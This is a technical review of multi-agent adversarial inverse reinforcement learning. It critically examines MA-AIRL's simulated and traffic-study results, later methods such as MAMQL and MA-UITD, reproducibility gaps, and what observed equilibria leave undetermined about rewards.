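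With several agents, the true reward may not be an optimum even under conditions that would make it one for a single agent. Suppose the corridor leads either to a "passed" state, where each robot receives its reward, or to a "blocked" state, where it receives nothing. The transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state, as Fu and colleagues require. But from robot 1's point of view the next state is random, because it depends on robot 2's choice. With the true reward as g and the true values as h, f for keeping left would be 0.06 when the robots pass and −3.94 when they block each other. A flexible discriminator that receives the joint action would instead learn f = log 0.979 ≈ −0.02 in both cases, which is the average of these two numbers weighted by how often robot 2 goes left and right.

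## What did the MA-AIRL experiments recover?

In simulated games, MA-AIRL learned policies that scored close to the experts, and reward functions that correlated with the true rewards at about 0.67 to 0.88 (Pearson). Yu and colleagues measured these correlations only in the games that had produced the demonstrations, and they did not train new policies on the learned rewards. In later studies, researchers applied the algorithm to recordings of cyclists, pedestrians, motorcyclists and drivers. Nobody knows these people's true rewards, so the researchers could check the predicted movements but not the learned rewards.

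### Three simulated tasks

Yu and colleagues took their tasks from particle environments that Lowe and colleagues published in 2017. These are small simulated worlds where agents move among landmarks and can get in each other's way.

- In cooperative navigation, three agents work together to reach three landmarks.
- In cooperative communication, a speaker and a listener work together to get to one particular landmark.
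- In competitive keep-away, one agent tries to reach a target landmark. An adversary tries to stop it, but has to infer from its movements which landmark is the target.

The experiments first used MACK to train expert policies on the true rewards. The experts then produced 200 episodes of 50 time steps each, or 10,000 joint actions. MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL both started from behaviour cloning on these demonstrations. Neither algorithm had information about whether the agents were cooperating or competing. The only regularisation of the rewards was a penalty on large reward parameters.

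These experts choose their actions independently, whereas the derivation assumes that they follow an LSBRE. Yu and colleagues did not check how close the experts' behaviour was to an LSBRE. The mismatch may matter little in these tasks. In the corridor, each robot commits to one side for the whole meeting. In a particle world, a single action usually changes an agent's course only slightly, and the others can respond at the next step. An agent's best action therefore depends little on what the others do at the same moment, so the LSBRE is close to a set of independent policies. Because LSBRE and QRE then predict nearly the same behaviour, these tasks cannot show whether LSBRE describes agents better.

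### How well the policies imitated the experts

In the cooperative tasks, all agents share one reward, so Yu and colleagues compared the expected returns of the learned policies with those of expert and random policies.

| Policies | Return in navigation | Return in communication |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | −43.2 ± 2.7 | −12.71 ± 1.61 |
| MA-AIRL | −47.5 ± 2.5 | −12.73 ± 1.56 |
| MA-GAIL | −52.8 ± 3.0 | −12.81 ± 1.60 |
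| Random | −391.3 ± 10.1 | −125.8 ± 3.5 |

In navigation, MA-AIRL falls short of the experts by 4.3 and MA-GAIL by 9.6. But both do well on a scale where random play scores 0 and the experts score 100, with MA-AIRL at 98.8 and MA-GAIL at 97.2.

The paper describes the ± figures as variances across random seeds but does not give the number of seeds. Whether they are variances or standard deviations, MA-AIRL's lead in navigation is larger than the typical variation between runs. Its lead in communication is less than a tenth of that variation. Yu and colleagues conclude that MA-AIRL consistently performs better in all the environments, but the two algorithms tie in communication because both reach the experts' level.

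The comparison also lacks a result for behaviour cloning alone. Song and colleagues had already found that MA-GAIL outperforms cloning, but without a cloning score for these experts, we cannot tell how much of either method's score comes from the adversarial training rather than the starting point.

In keep-away, a low return can result from either a poor policy or a strong opponent, so Yu and colleagues tested each learned policy against an expert. Following Song and colleagues, they count a learned policy as better if its return is higher and its opponent's is lower. They report only the return of the agent that seeks the target.

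| Agent seeking the target | Adversary | Return of the agent seeking the target |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | −6.804 ± 0.316 |
| MA-AIRL | Expert | −6.785 ± 0.312 |
| MA-GAIL | Expert | −6.978 ± 0.305 |
| Expert | MA-AIRL | −7.367 ± 0.311 |
| Expert | MA-GAIL | −6.919 ± 0.298 |

MA-AIRL's target-seeker does as well as the expert, and MA-GAIL's does slightly worse. The ranking of the adversaries depends on the criterion. By the paper's criterion, MA-AIRL's adversary is better than MA-GAIL's because it reduces the expert's return further, from −6.804 to −7.367. But a perfect imitation of the expert adversary would have left the return at −6.804. MA-GAIL's adversary came within 0.12 of that figure, while MA-AIRL's missed it by 0.56, so MA-AIRL was the worse imitator here.

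This result doesn't fit the theory, in which MA-AIRL's policies equal the experts' at the optimum. Perhaps training had not reached the optimum. Or perhaps the expert adversary played imperfectly and MA-AIRL learned the adversary's goal well enough to pursue it more effectively, which would be evidence for the quality of the learned reward. The adversary's return under the true reward would help decide between these explanations, but the paper does not report it.

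### How closely the rewards matched

Because the games were simulated, Yu and colleagues could compare the learned rewards directly with the true ones. They used two correlation coefficients, which both run from −1 to 1. Pearson's measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's compares only the rankings. As the learned reward, they used the reward estimator gᵢ for MA-AIRL and the logarithm of the discriminator's output for MA-GAIL, which has no separate reward function.

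| Task | Pearson, MA-AIRL | Pearson, MA-GAIL | Spearman, MA-AIRL | Spearman, MA-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.882 | 0.556 | 0.934 | 0.792 |
| Communication | 0.848 | 0.612 | 0.936 | 0.879 |
| Keep-away, target-seeker | 0.720 | 0.497 | 0.534 | 0.424 |
| Keep-away, adversary | 0.667 | 0.392 | 0.907 | 0.653 |
| Keep-away, average | 0.694 | 0.445 | 0.721 | 0.538 |

The squared Pearson coefficient is the share of the variation in the true reward that a linear function of the learned reward would account for. For MA-AIRL it is about 78% in navigation and 72% in communication, but only 52% for the target-seeker in keep-away and 44% for the adversary. For the cooperative tasks, Yu and colleagues also report how much the coefficients vary between the agents' separately learned rewards. The spread is small in navigation (0.028 for Pearson) and larger in communication (0.099). These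 figures come from only three agents in one task and two in the other, so they are a poor guide to how much the results would vary between training runs.

The learned rewards for the two agents in keep-away are inaccurate in different ways. The adversary's puts outcomes in nearly the right order but gets the size of the gaps between them wrong. The target-seeker's has a higher Pearson than Spearman coefficient, which can happen when the learned and true rewards agree closely on a few extreme outcomes but not on ordinary ones. The weaker overall results are consistent with opposed incentives causing trouble, as they do in matching pennies. But keep-away also differs from the other tasks in that the adversary doesn't know the target, so one competitive task can't identify the cause.

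MA-GAIL is a weak baseline for recovering rewards because its discriminator should become uninformative as training succeeds. Yu and colleagues plot this in navigation, where MA-GAIL's Pearson correlation starts high and then falls sharply, while MA-AIRL's stays high. This supports their account of how the two discriminators differ, but it also means that the final figures compare the methods at a point that is unfavourable to MA-GAIL. The paper includes no other method designed to recover rewards. It would have been useful to include the log-probabilities of a cloned policy, which fᵢ should approximate once behaviour matches, to show how much closer gᵢ comes to the true reward than they do.

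Yu and colleagues also found that the learned rewards of cooperating agents correlate highly with one another, and they suggest that MA-AIRL had recovered the agents' common interest. Some correlation was inevitable, because if two learned rewards each have a correlation of 0.882 with the same true reward on the same data, their correlation with each other is at least 0.56. Agents with separate goals could also have correlated rewards. For example, if three agents each cared only about reaching their own landmark, their rewards would still rise together in episodes where all three succeeded.

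### What a high correlation can hide

A learned reward can correlate well with the true one and still omit what the agent is rewarded for. For example, when both robots in the corridor keep left with probability 0.979, the function learned for robot 1 rewards going left but not passing. Its Pearson correlation with the true reward is still about 0.69 on the robots' own play, because robot 2 is nearly always on the left, so the robots nearly always pass when robot 1 goes left and nearly always block each other when it goes right. If robot 2 always kept right, the correlation would be −1. The example shows that a correlation of 0.69 is compatible with such an error, but it doesn't show that MA-AIRL made this error in keep-away. Testing that would require measuring the correlation on play that differs from the demonstrations.

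Both coefficients also ignore the scale of the reward. With λ = 1, as in MA-AIRL, the correct reward for passing is 4. A learned reward of 0.4 would correlate perfectly with it, but robots trained on 0.4 with the entropy bonus would have only one equilibrium, in which each picks between its two actions with equal probability and they block each other half the time. With the correct reward, there are two equilibria in which they pass in 96% of meetings.

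Yu and colleagues first describe the comparison as one between rewards for the same state–action pairs, then as one between returns for each trajectory. The difference matters because potential shaping nearly cancels over a trajectory. If gᵢ were the true reward plus a large shaping term, it could correlate poorly with the true reward at each step, yet its returns could correlate almost perfectly with the true returns. A high correlation between returns is therefore weaker evidence than a high correlation between rewards that the algorithm has separated the reward from the shaping.

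A more direct test would be to train new policies on the learned rewards, ideally in a game with different rules or a different layout. Yu and colleagues list re-optimising rewards in new environments as an advantage of IRL, but they did not test it. They report returns only for policies trained alongside the discriminators in the original games.

### Cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists

Traffic engineers simulate road users to assess the safety of a design before anyone builds it. According to *Modeling Motorcyclist–Pedestrian Near Misses* (2022), the usual simulation packages follow rules that tend to avoid collisions, and they do not represent realistically how people behave when a collision threatens. A model in which each road user pursues a reward might predict when people swerve, brake or walk on. Several studies have used MA-AIRL to build one, with much the same procedure:

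1. Computer vision software extracts the paths of road users from video.
2. MA-AIRL learns a reward for each type of road user, such as cyclist and pedestrian.
3. MACK trains the policies, which then generate simulated encounters.
4. The researchers compare the simulated paths and evasive actions with the recorded ones.

*Markov-game modeling of cyclist-pedestrian interactions in shared spaces* (Alsaleh and Sayed, 2021) applied MA-AIRL to three spaces shared by cyclists and pedestrians in Vancouver and New York City. It compared MA-AIRL with Gaussian process IRL, a single-agent method that can fit non-linear rewards but treats the other road user as part of the environment. MA-AIRL predicted cyclists' and pedestrians' behaviour and evasive actions significantly more accurately.

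*Modeling Motorcyclist–Pedestrian Near Misses* reports a similar result from the same comparison for conflicts between motorcyclists and pedestrians in Shanghai. It also reports accurate predictions of post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other arriving there. A short time indicates a near miss. Nasernejad, in *Modeling pedestrian behavior in pedestrian-vehicle near misses using inverse reinforcement learning algorithms* (2021), fitted both kinds of model to conflicts between pedestrians and vehicles at a congested Shanghai intersection. Both predicted the pedestrians' paths, swerves and changes of speed with high accuracy.

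Abu Khuzam (2025), in *What is the impact of jaywalking on pedestrian interaction behavior?*, used MA-AIRL to model pedestrians and drivers at intersections with traffic lights. Jaywalkers moved faster and less predictably than other pedestrians, came closer to vehicles, and had shorter post-encroachment times. MA-AIRL learned both kinds of behaviour adequately, but the differences between them can be measured from the paths alone, without inferring rewards.

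The abstracts of these studies give no error figures, only descriptions such as "significantly more accurate". The studies are also less independent than their number suggests, because three of the data sets come from Shanghai and at least four of the projects were theses at the University of British Columbia. One of these theses, Mah'd Alsaleh's *Development of a multi-agent based simulation model for cyclist-pedestrian interactions* (2021), uses the Vancouver and New York recordings.

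### What the traffic studies say about rewards

The comparison with Gaussian process IRL does not isolate the effect of modelling both road users as decision-makers, because MA-AIRL also represents the reward with a neural network and learns it by adversarial training. Nasernejad attributes the multi-agent model's ability to capture more complex behaviour to its highly non-linear reward function, which a single-agent model could also have. Single-agent AIRL with the same networks would be a better control, because it would differ only in how it treats the other road user.

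*Modelling motorcyclist-pedestrian interactions using inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrade Lanzaro, 2021) also studied motorcyclists and pedestrians in Shanghai. It compared a multi-agent model with a single-agent model in which the motorcyclist makes decisions and the pedestrian's behaviour over time is already known. The multi-agent model predicted paths and evasive actions better, but both models predicted post-encroachment time reasonably well. Accurate post-encroachment times are therefore not evidence that one has to model both people's decisions.

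Accurate paths are direct evidence about the policies but only indirect evidence about the rewards. MA-GAIL could predict paths just as accurately without producing a usable reward. Alsaleh and Sayed go further and state that the single-agent rewards "failed to capture the equilibrium solution concept", unlike the multi-agent ones. A single-agent reward can reflect the other person's habits instead of the agent's own preferences. But the same error can occur in MA-AIRL, as it does with the robots that keep left, even though MA-AIRL learns a separate reward for each road user.

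Accurate predictions also do not confirm that road users play an LSBRE. Mah'd Alsaleh tested both Nash equilibrium and LSBRE as theories of how cyclists and pedestrians behave. Testing these theories on traffic data is reasonable, but any accuracy in MA-AIRL's simulations comes from its independent policies, not from an LSBRE.

Recordings of many strangers with different habits can reveal a concern for coordination that does not show in a log of a single pair. Suppose that half of many pairs of robots have settled on the left and half on the right, each pair playing the corresponding QRE at λ = 4. In the pooled log, the robots use both sides equally often and are on the same side in 96% of meetings. From this log, a fully trained discriminator that receives joint actions would recover a reward of about 3.1 for matching the other robot's side. That is below the true value of 4, but from the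 log of any one pair it would recover no such reward at all.

The Shanghai studies lose part of this advantage because they select encounters by outcome. They use conflicts and near misses, whereas the likelihood assumes that the demonstrations are a fair sample of what the agents do. Suppose that pedestrians wait for an approaching motorcycle in 95 of 100 encounters and walk on in the other five, which become near misses. A model fitted only to the near misses would describe pedestrians who always walk on, and its reward would make them look indifferent to the danger. Such a model may still predict how people swerve or brake once a conflict has begun, but it cannot predict how often a new road layout would lead to conflicts, because its data leave out the encounters in which people avoided them.

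## What have later methods changed?

Later methods can handle more agents and learn from fewer demonstrations than MA-AIRL, and some need neither a discriminator nor access to the environment. Several of their developers also reran MA-AIRL for comparison. In the one rerun that included MA-GAIL, MA-AIRL again learned the more useful rewards. However, the reruns did not match the correlations with the true rewards that Yu and colleagues reported.

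### Demonstrators with different goals

MA-AIRL learns a separate reward for each agent, so it needs recordings in which the same agents appear throughout. A motorway recording shows many drivers, each only briefly, so no driver provides enough data for a separate reward. Sharing one reward among all drivers would ignore their differences.

Gruver, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables*, give all drivers one reward function r(s, a, z), where z is a hidden variable that differs between drivers. If z stood for impatience, for example, the same function could describe both hurried and relaxed drivers. The likelihood of a driver's trajectory τ is then an average over all possible values of z. The logarithm of this average is difficult to maximise, so they maximise a lower bound on it:

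E[R(τ, z) − log Z(z) − log q(z | τ) + log p(z)], with z drawn from q(z | τ).

Here p(z) is a normal distribution, and q(z | τ) is a network that estimates z from the driver's trajectory. R − log Z is the log-likelihood for a single agent with a known z, so AIRL can handle it once the discriminator receives z as input. The remaining terms keep the network's estimates close to p(z). An additional loss trains the policy to reproduce a recorded trajectory when it receives the z inferred from that trajectory.

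Gruver and colleagues tested this on motorway traffic and on aircraft near airports. Since nobody knows the true rewards, they measured how far the simulated vehicles strayed from the recorded ones. Adding z reduced the average distance from 5.03 to 4.93 metres for cars and from 670 to 596 metres for aircraft. They don't report how much the results vary between runs, so the 2% gain for cars may be noise. They compared the method only with a version of itself without z, not with MA-AIRL's separate rewards.

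A hidden variable can also hide a preference for coordination. If many pairs of robots have each settled on a side, half on the left and half on the right, the pooled log shows that robots want to match their partners. But if z takes one value for robots that keep left and another for those that keep right, a preference for one side explains each robot's behaviour just as well. This explanation requires partners to always prefer the same side by coincidence, but the objective does not penalise that because it adds up the agents' likelihoods separately.

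Agents may also care about one another. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model each agent's reward as its own intrinsic reward plus an altruism weight times the average intrinsic reward of the others. A robot that acts as if passing were worth 1 may value it at 1 for itself, or at 0.5 for itself and 0.5 for its partner's sake. To distinguish these cases, they use recordings of the same agents in different groups. If a new partner gains nothing from passing, the altruistic robot has less reason to pass, while the selfish robot has as much reason as before. They used MA-AIRL as a baseline in random Markov games and in Overcooked, a cooking game. They report that designing altruistic agents with rewards that mix up the two motives can produce hostile policies. Their analysis assumes that every general-sum game has a unique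 QRE, which is false for the corridor.

### More agents and fewer demonstrations

MACK, the reinforcement learning algorithm inside MA-AIRL, gives each agent a critic that takes every agent's observations and actions as input. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, Jeon and colleagues replaced MACK with an algorithm whose critics use attention. Each critic receives its own agent's observation and action, plus a weighted average of summaries of the other agents. The weights are a softmax of learned relevance scores, so a critic can give most of the weight to the few agents that matter at the moment. The average has the same length for any number of agents, and all critics share the network that computes it.

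The number of parameters in the resulting method, MA-DAAC, grows linearly with the number of agents. MACK's parameter count grows only quadratically if N critics each take N inputs of fixed length, although the paper describes its growth as exponential.

MA-DAAC also needs less interaction with the environment because it trains on old experience. This departs from the theory, in which the discriminator compares demonstrations with samples from the current policy. In the smaller tasks, the buffer of 1,250,000 steps could hold the whole training run of 50,000 25-step episodes, so the discriminators continued to train on behaviour from much earlier policies. Jeon and colleagues found no harm from this and suggest that it may even make the rewards more robust, because MA-AIRL's discriminators can overfit to the latest behaviour.

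They used the three particle tasks from the MA-AIRL paper and a larger one called Rover Tower. In Rover Tower, half the agents are rovers that have to reach a destination, and the other half are immobile towers that know the destinations and send messages. They then used the learned rewards to train new policies in the same game, a test that Yu and colleagues' paper doesn't include. The table gives the scores with 200 demonstrations.

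| Method | Imitation, 8 agents | Imitation, 16 agents | New policies, 8 agents | New policies, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-GAIL | 129.9 | 104.9 | 44.8 | 58.0 |
| MA-AIRL | 131.5 | 108.5 | 92.7 | 84.5 |
| MA-DAAC | 129.9 | 113.1 | 108.9 | 106.9 |

The experts scored 127.5 with eight agents and 123.9 with sixteen, while random play scored about −8 and −7. With eight agents, all three methods imitated the experts about equally well, but their learned rewards differed greatly in usefulness. With sixteen agents and only 50 demonstrations, MA-DAAC also imitated the experts best, scoring 82.2 against 47.5 for MA-AIRL and 41.0 for MA-GAIL.

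In these results, each discriminator received only one agent's own observations and actions. When the discriminators received every agent's observations in the eight-agent game, new policies trained on MA-AIRL's rewards scored −48.5, far below random play. Jeon and colleagues think such discriminators do poorly in large games because their training has higher variance.

These joint discriminators used rewards that ignore actions, as Fu and colleagues recommend for transfer. With separate discriminators, that restriction causes another problem. In the communication task, the speaker's own observation never changes during an episode, so a reward based only on that observation cannot depend on the message the speaker sends.

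Another way to reduce the number of demonstrations needed is to rotate and reflect existing ones. In *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025) add these copies to the data and also train the discriminators on transformed samples. With n rotations and n reflections, each demonstration can provide up to 2n examples. They prove that the upper bound on the reward error is no larger with the added data, and report that their method learned effective policies from fewer demonstrations in three simulated tasks and on physical robots. However, their proof treats the joint policy as optimal for a single reward, so it does not cover agents with conflicting goals.

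The method also assumes that the experts' policies are symmetric. Robots that have settled on keeping left violate this assumption, because reflecting their log adds meetings in which both keep right. These added meetings would still help in learning the reward, because they make the log resemble one pooled from pairs with different habits. A discriminator that receives joint actions can learn a reward for matching from such a log.

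### Very large populations

When there are thousands of similar agents, each one has little effect on the others. A mean-field game therefore describes the population by the share μ(s) of agents in each state s. Each agent's reward r(s, a, μ) and transitions depend on μ. At an equilibrium, the agents' policy is a best response to μ and also produces μ. Agents can choose their actions independently given the state and μ, so they do not need the kind of coordination signal that LSBRE may require.

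Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, add the entropy bonus to each agent's objective and learn the reward in three steps:

1. Estimate μ at each time step by counting how many of the recorded agents are in each state.
2. Hold these estimates fixed, which leaves a single-agent problem.
3. Apply AIRL to that problem, with μ as an additional input to the reward and the potential.

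Chen and colleagues assume that the regularised equilibrium is unique. They can guarantee this only when λ is small, so that the entropy bonus is large relative to the rewards. They set λ to 1 because the rewards can be rescaled, but rescaling doesn't reduce several equilibria to one. Their learning step works without assuming uniqueness, because an agent has exactly one softmax policy against a fixed population. They need the assumption to predict the population's behaviour from a reward.

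Fixing μ also limits what can be inferred about the reward from the data. If nearly everyone in a population keeps left, each agent's behaviour fits both a reward for keeping left and a reward for following the majority.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on five simulated games, including models of malware, virus infection and product investment. After learning a reward from 100 trajectories, they changed the transition rules and measured how far the policy computed from that reward deviated from the true equilibrium policy. Their method had the smallest deviation in every game, but the margin varied. In the investment game its deviation was 0.24, compared with 0.78 and 1.06 for two earlier mean-field methods, while in the virus game it was 1.48, compared with 1.55 and 1.76. They gave each learned policy the true population behaviour under the new rules, so the test did not check whether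 the learned reward could predict that behaviour. They did not compare their method with MA-AIRL.

An earlier method based on strict equilibrium did slightly better in all five games when the demonstrators were perfectly rational, but it did worse in all of them at λ = 10.

### Training without a discriminator

Adversarial training can be unstable because the policies and discriminators keep changing in response to each other. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, avoid this with a method called MAMQL, which extends the single-agent method IQ-Learn. Each agent has a critic Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ), the value of its own action averaged over the others' policies. With λ = 1, the critic determines everything else:

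- The policy is the softmax of Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) over the agent's actions.
- The value of a state is Vᵢ(s) = log Σ exp Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ).
- The averaged reward is r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − γE[Vᵢ(s′)].

The last line is the inverse soft-Q step. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and has to solve for Q. Here the algorithm starts from Q and obtains the reward by subtraction. It can therefore search over critics instead of rewards, without having to train a policy for each candidate. For each agent it minimises

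(1 − γ) E[Vᵢ(s₀)] − E[φ(r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ))],

where s₀ is the initial state, the second average is over the demonstrations, and φ is a function that regularises the reward.

If φ(x) = x, this is the behaviour cloning loss. The discounted average of Vᵢ(s) − γVᵢ(s′) over the demonstrations equals (1 − γ) times the initial value, so the loss reduces to the average of Vᵢ(s) − Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ), which is −log πᵢ(aᵢ | s). Potential shaping changes the reward but not this loss.

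Haynam and colleagues use φ(x) = x − x²/4, which penalises large rewards and so helps to select among the shaped versions. The penalty also affects the policy. For a robot that keeps left in 97.9% of meetings, minimising the loss exactly gives a policy that keeps left in only about 95%, and the estimated advantage of left falls from 3.83 to about 2.9.

MAMQL imposes the QRE condition on the policies, although the paper attributes it to Yu and colleagues' theory. This condition suits agents that act independently better than LSBRE does. But a critic that averages over the other agents' actions determines only the average reward. Robot 1 in the corridor has two averages but four unknown rewards, one for each joint action. A separate network fits a reward over joint actions to these averages. It could learn either a reward for passing or a preference for left, because both give the same averages.

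The experiments used three games. In Gems, two agents earn 1 for collecting a gem of their own colour and 6 each for collecting purple gems together. In Overcooked, two cooks make soup together, and in the driving task four cars cross a junction. The table gives average returns.

| Policies | Gems, per agent | Overcooked | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
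| IQ-Learn with joint-action critics | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL converged in 4,000 to 13,000 episodes. The paper lists 100,000 episodes for MA-AIRL in all three games, which looks more like a training limit than a measured convergence time.

MA-AIRL did worse than behaviour cloning in Gems and in driving. Since Yu and colleagues' algorithm starts from cloned policies, either the adversarial training made them worse or the version tested started from something else. Haynam and colleagues also report that, by squared error, MAMQL's rewards were 3 to 300 times closer to the true ones than the baselines' were. This measure penalises a method for multiplying the reward by a constant or adding potential shaping, even if the reward is otherwise right.

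### Learning without access to the environment

MA-AIRL has to run its policies in the environment, which is impossible if the only data are recordings of animals and there is no realistic simulator. In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead learn rewards from a fixed set of recordings. They assume that agent i's reward depends only on the state it reaches, s′, and write it as rᵢ(s′) = Φ(s′) · wᵢ. All agents share the features Φ, which might describe distances, and each agent has its own weights wᵢ.

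For each agent, a network Ψ̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) predicts the discounted total of future features after an action, averaged over what the others do. The value of the action is then Ψ̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) · wᵢ, and the policy is a softmax of these values. Training alternates between two objectives:

- The recorded actions should be probable under the softmax.
- The predictions should be consistent over time, so that Ψ̄ᵢ at one step is close to Φ(s′) plus γ times Ψ̄ᵢ at the next recorded step.

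The recordings contain samples of the next states and of the other agents' actions, so the method needs neither a simulator nor a model of the environment.

Averaging over the other agents' actions can correct one of MA-AIRL's errors. Suppose each robot keeps left with probability 0.979 and the recorded state shows only whether they passed. A robot that keeps left then passes 97.9% of the time and one that keeps right passes 2.1% of the time, so the advantage of left is 0.958 times the reward for passing. The advantage in the data is 3.83, and dividing it by 0.958 gives the correct reward of 4. The result depends on which features the researcher chooses, however, because if the state also shows which side each robot took, a preference for left fits the data equally well.

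Zhang and colleagues look for a representative reward that is compatible with the data, meaning that it makes the recorded actions more probable than the alternatives. They do not claim to recover the true reward. In a cooperative task with two agents and two landmarks, policies from their method, MA-UITD, had a return of −21.85, compared with −21.59 for the experts, −22.14 for MA-AIRL and −28.10 for MAMQL. In their version of Gems, MA-UITD had a return of 2.95, compared with 3.58 for the experts, 0.52 for MA-AIRL and 2.59 for MAMQL.

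They also applied the method to pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to get a reward. One mouse usually led and the other followed. In five pairs, the inferred rewards for being close to the partner were higher for followers than for leaders (p = 0.026). This may be because of the task rather than because followers enjoy company. Followers had a practical reason to stay close, and an inferred reward based on positions and distance could represent that as a preference for closeness.

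MA-UITD assumes that each agent's beliefs about the others match their recorded behaviour. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same framework allows other beliefs, such as those in level-k reasoning, where a level-1 agent responds to a simple level-0 behaviour, a level-2 agent responds to level 1, and so on. This gives one prediction for each reward without requiring an equilibrium, but the prediction depends on level 0. In the corridor at λ = 4, if level-0 robots keep left 60% of the time, level-1 robots do so 69% of the time and level-2 robots 82%. If level-0 robots keep left half the time, so do robots at every higher level. Bergerson describes a method of this kind for drivers who have to merge. It assumes that each driver's level is constant, but the driving data suggested that levels fluctuate early in an interaction.

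### Continuous control

If actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the sum in the softmax becomes an integral, which is usually hard to compute. Maximum-entropy dynamic games make it tractable when rewards are quadratic and the dynamics linear. Suppose two robots choose positions x₁ and x₂, and robot i receives b x₁x₂ − xᵢ²/2. If robot 2's average position is m₂, robot 1's softmax response is a normal distribution with mean b m₂ and variance 1/λ. The same holds for robot 2, so m₁ = b m₂ and m₂ = b m₁. Unless b is 1 or −1, the only solution is m₁ = m₂ = 0, so the game has a single QRE for every λ, and λ affects only the variance of the actions.

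The reward in a real corridor is not quadratic, because robots have two good ways to pass each other. Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila's GS-CIOC (2021), as Zhang and colleagues describe it, uses linear-quadratic approximations around the demonstrations. If the recorded robots pass on the left, the approximation covers only that convention, so the demonstrations determine the equilibrium and the model does not describe passing on the right. GS-CIOC also requires known dynamics and a specified type of equilibrium.

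Bergerson reports on a maximum-entropy method for a simulated game in which two people control a ball on a beam. The method was robust to noisy measurements when the players cooperated on a combined cost function. When each player pursued their own cost function, the estimates deteriorated once the noise exceeded about a tenth of the signal's amplitude (a signal-to-noise ratio below 20 decibels).

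MA-UITD avoids the integral by comparing each recorded action with a sample of alternatives, and it does not need quadratic rewards. In the cooperative task with continuous actions, its return was −36.8, compared with −33.3 for the experts. In a competitive task, its adversary scored −2.29, compared with −0.06 for the expert.

The sampling may distort the rewards, because the alternatives come from the expert's actions in other states and the loss does not correct for how often each action appears there. At the optimum, an action's score therefore reflects how much more common it is in a given state than overall. An agent that steers left equally often in every state would appear to have no preference for left.

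### How MA-AIRL performs in other hands

Jeon and colleagues' rerun is the only one here that includes MA-GAIL. It supports Yu and colleagues' main claim about the two methods, that MA-AIRL's rewards remain usable after training. The advantage also appears in the smaller tasks. With 200 demonstrations and separate discriminators, new policies trained on MA-AIRL's rewards scored −70.6 in navigation, better than the experts' −77.1, while those trained on MA-GAIL's scored −89.1. The two methods imitated the experts almost equally well, scoring −78.8 and −78.5.

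But Jeon and colleagues could not reproduce the reported correlations. They acknowledge that differences in implementation may be responsible. They wrote their own version, started from random policies instead of cloned ones, and regularised the discriminators differently. Their experts always took the most probable action, although AIRL's theory requires a stochastic expert. They also found that rewards with a low correlation could still train policies to expert level. Imitation therefore does not require a high correlation, and the corridor shows that a method can achieve one without recovering what an agent wants.

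The table gives Pearson correlations, which Zhang and colleagues measured on held-out transitions. They trained the experts for the two particle tasks with Yu and colleagues' implementation of multi-agent ACKTR.

| Task | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, two landmarks | 0.64 | −0.14 | 0.94 |
| Competitive, target-seeker | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Competitive, adversary | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
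| Gems | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Yu and colleagues had reported 0.88 for a similar cooperative task with three agents, and 0.72 and 0.67 for the two roles in a similar competitive one. The tasks are not identical, but the gap for the adversary is large. MA-UITD's figures are also higher because its assumptions suit the tests well. In the cooperative task, its reward features are distances between agents and landmarks, on which the true reward depends. All three methods received the same information, but only MA-UITD is designed around rewards for arriving in a state.

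The demonstrations for Gems were an equal mixture of fully cooperative and fully competitive play. The policies that MA-AIRL learned never collected a purple gem, while those of MAMQL and MA-UITD did so about half the time, like the experts. MA-AIRL's failure resembles its predicted behaviour in the corridor, where independent policies trained on a mixture of two conventions settle on one of them.

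The rankings also depend on who runs the comparison. MAMQL beat MA-AIRL in all three games in its developers' tests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, MAMQL's rewards correlated less well with the true rewards than MA-AIRL's did in every task, and MAMQL had a lower return in the cooperative task. Both groups say they tuned the baselines thoroughly. Each new method has come out ahead in its own developers' experiments, and none of these papers includes an independent comparison.

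## Which parts of the rewards does an observed equilibrium leave undetermined?

Even with unlimited observations of an equilibrium, we cannot determine when an agent receives its reward, how large the reward is, or how much the agent gains or loses from other agents' choices that it cannot influence. We can determine even less if the equilibrium is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), because each action's payoff then affects the agent's policy only through its average over the other agents' policies.

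When a game has a unique equilibrium, its reward leads to only one behaviour, but other rewards can lead to the same behaviour. At λ = 1, the corridor game has a single QRE, in which both robots choose at random with equal probabilities. This would still be the only QRE if passing were worth 0, 2 or −2. The likelihood is well defined for each of these rewards, but it is the same for all of them, so no log, however long, can distinguish them.

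### Potential shaping

Adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to a reward changes when the agent receives it but not how the agent should act. In a Markov game, each agent i can have its own potential Φᵢ. To prove this for the QRE, hold all policies fixed and suppose that the shaping lowers the value of every next state s′ by Φᵢ(s′). The term γΦᵢ(s′) in the new reward offsets that loss, so the value of a joint action changes from Qᵢ(s, a) to Qᵢ(s, a) − Φᵢ(s). Averaging over actions and adding the same entropy bonus as before gives Vᵢ(s) − Φᵢ(s), as supposed. In the softmax, every action in state s gains the same factor exp(−λΦᵢ(s)), which cancels, so each agent's best response and the set of QREs are unchanged.

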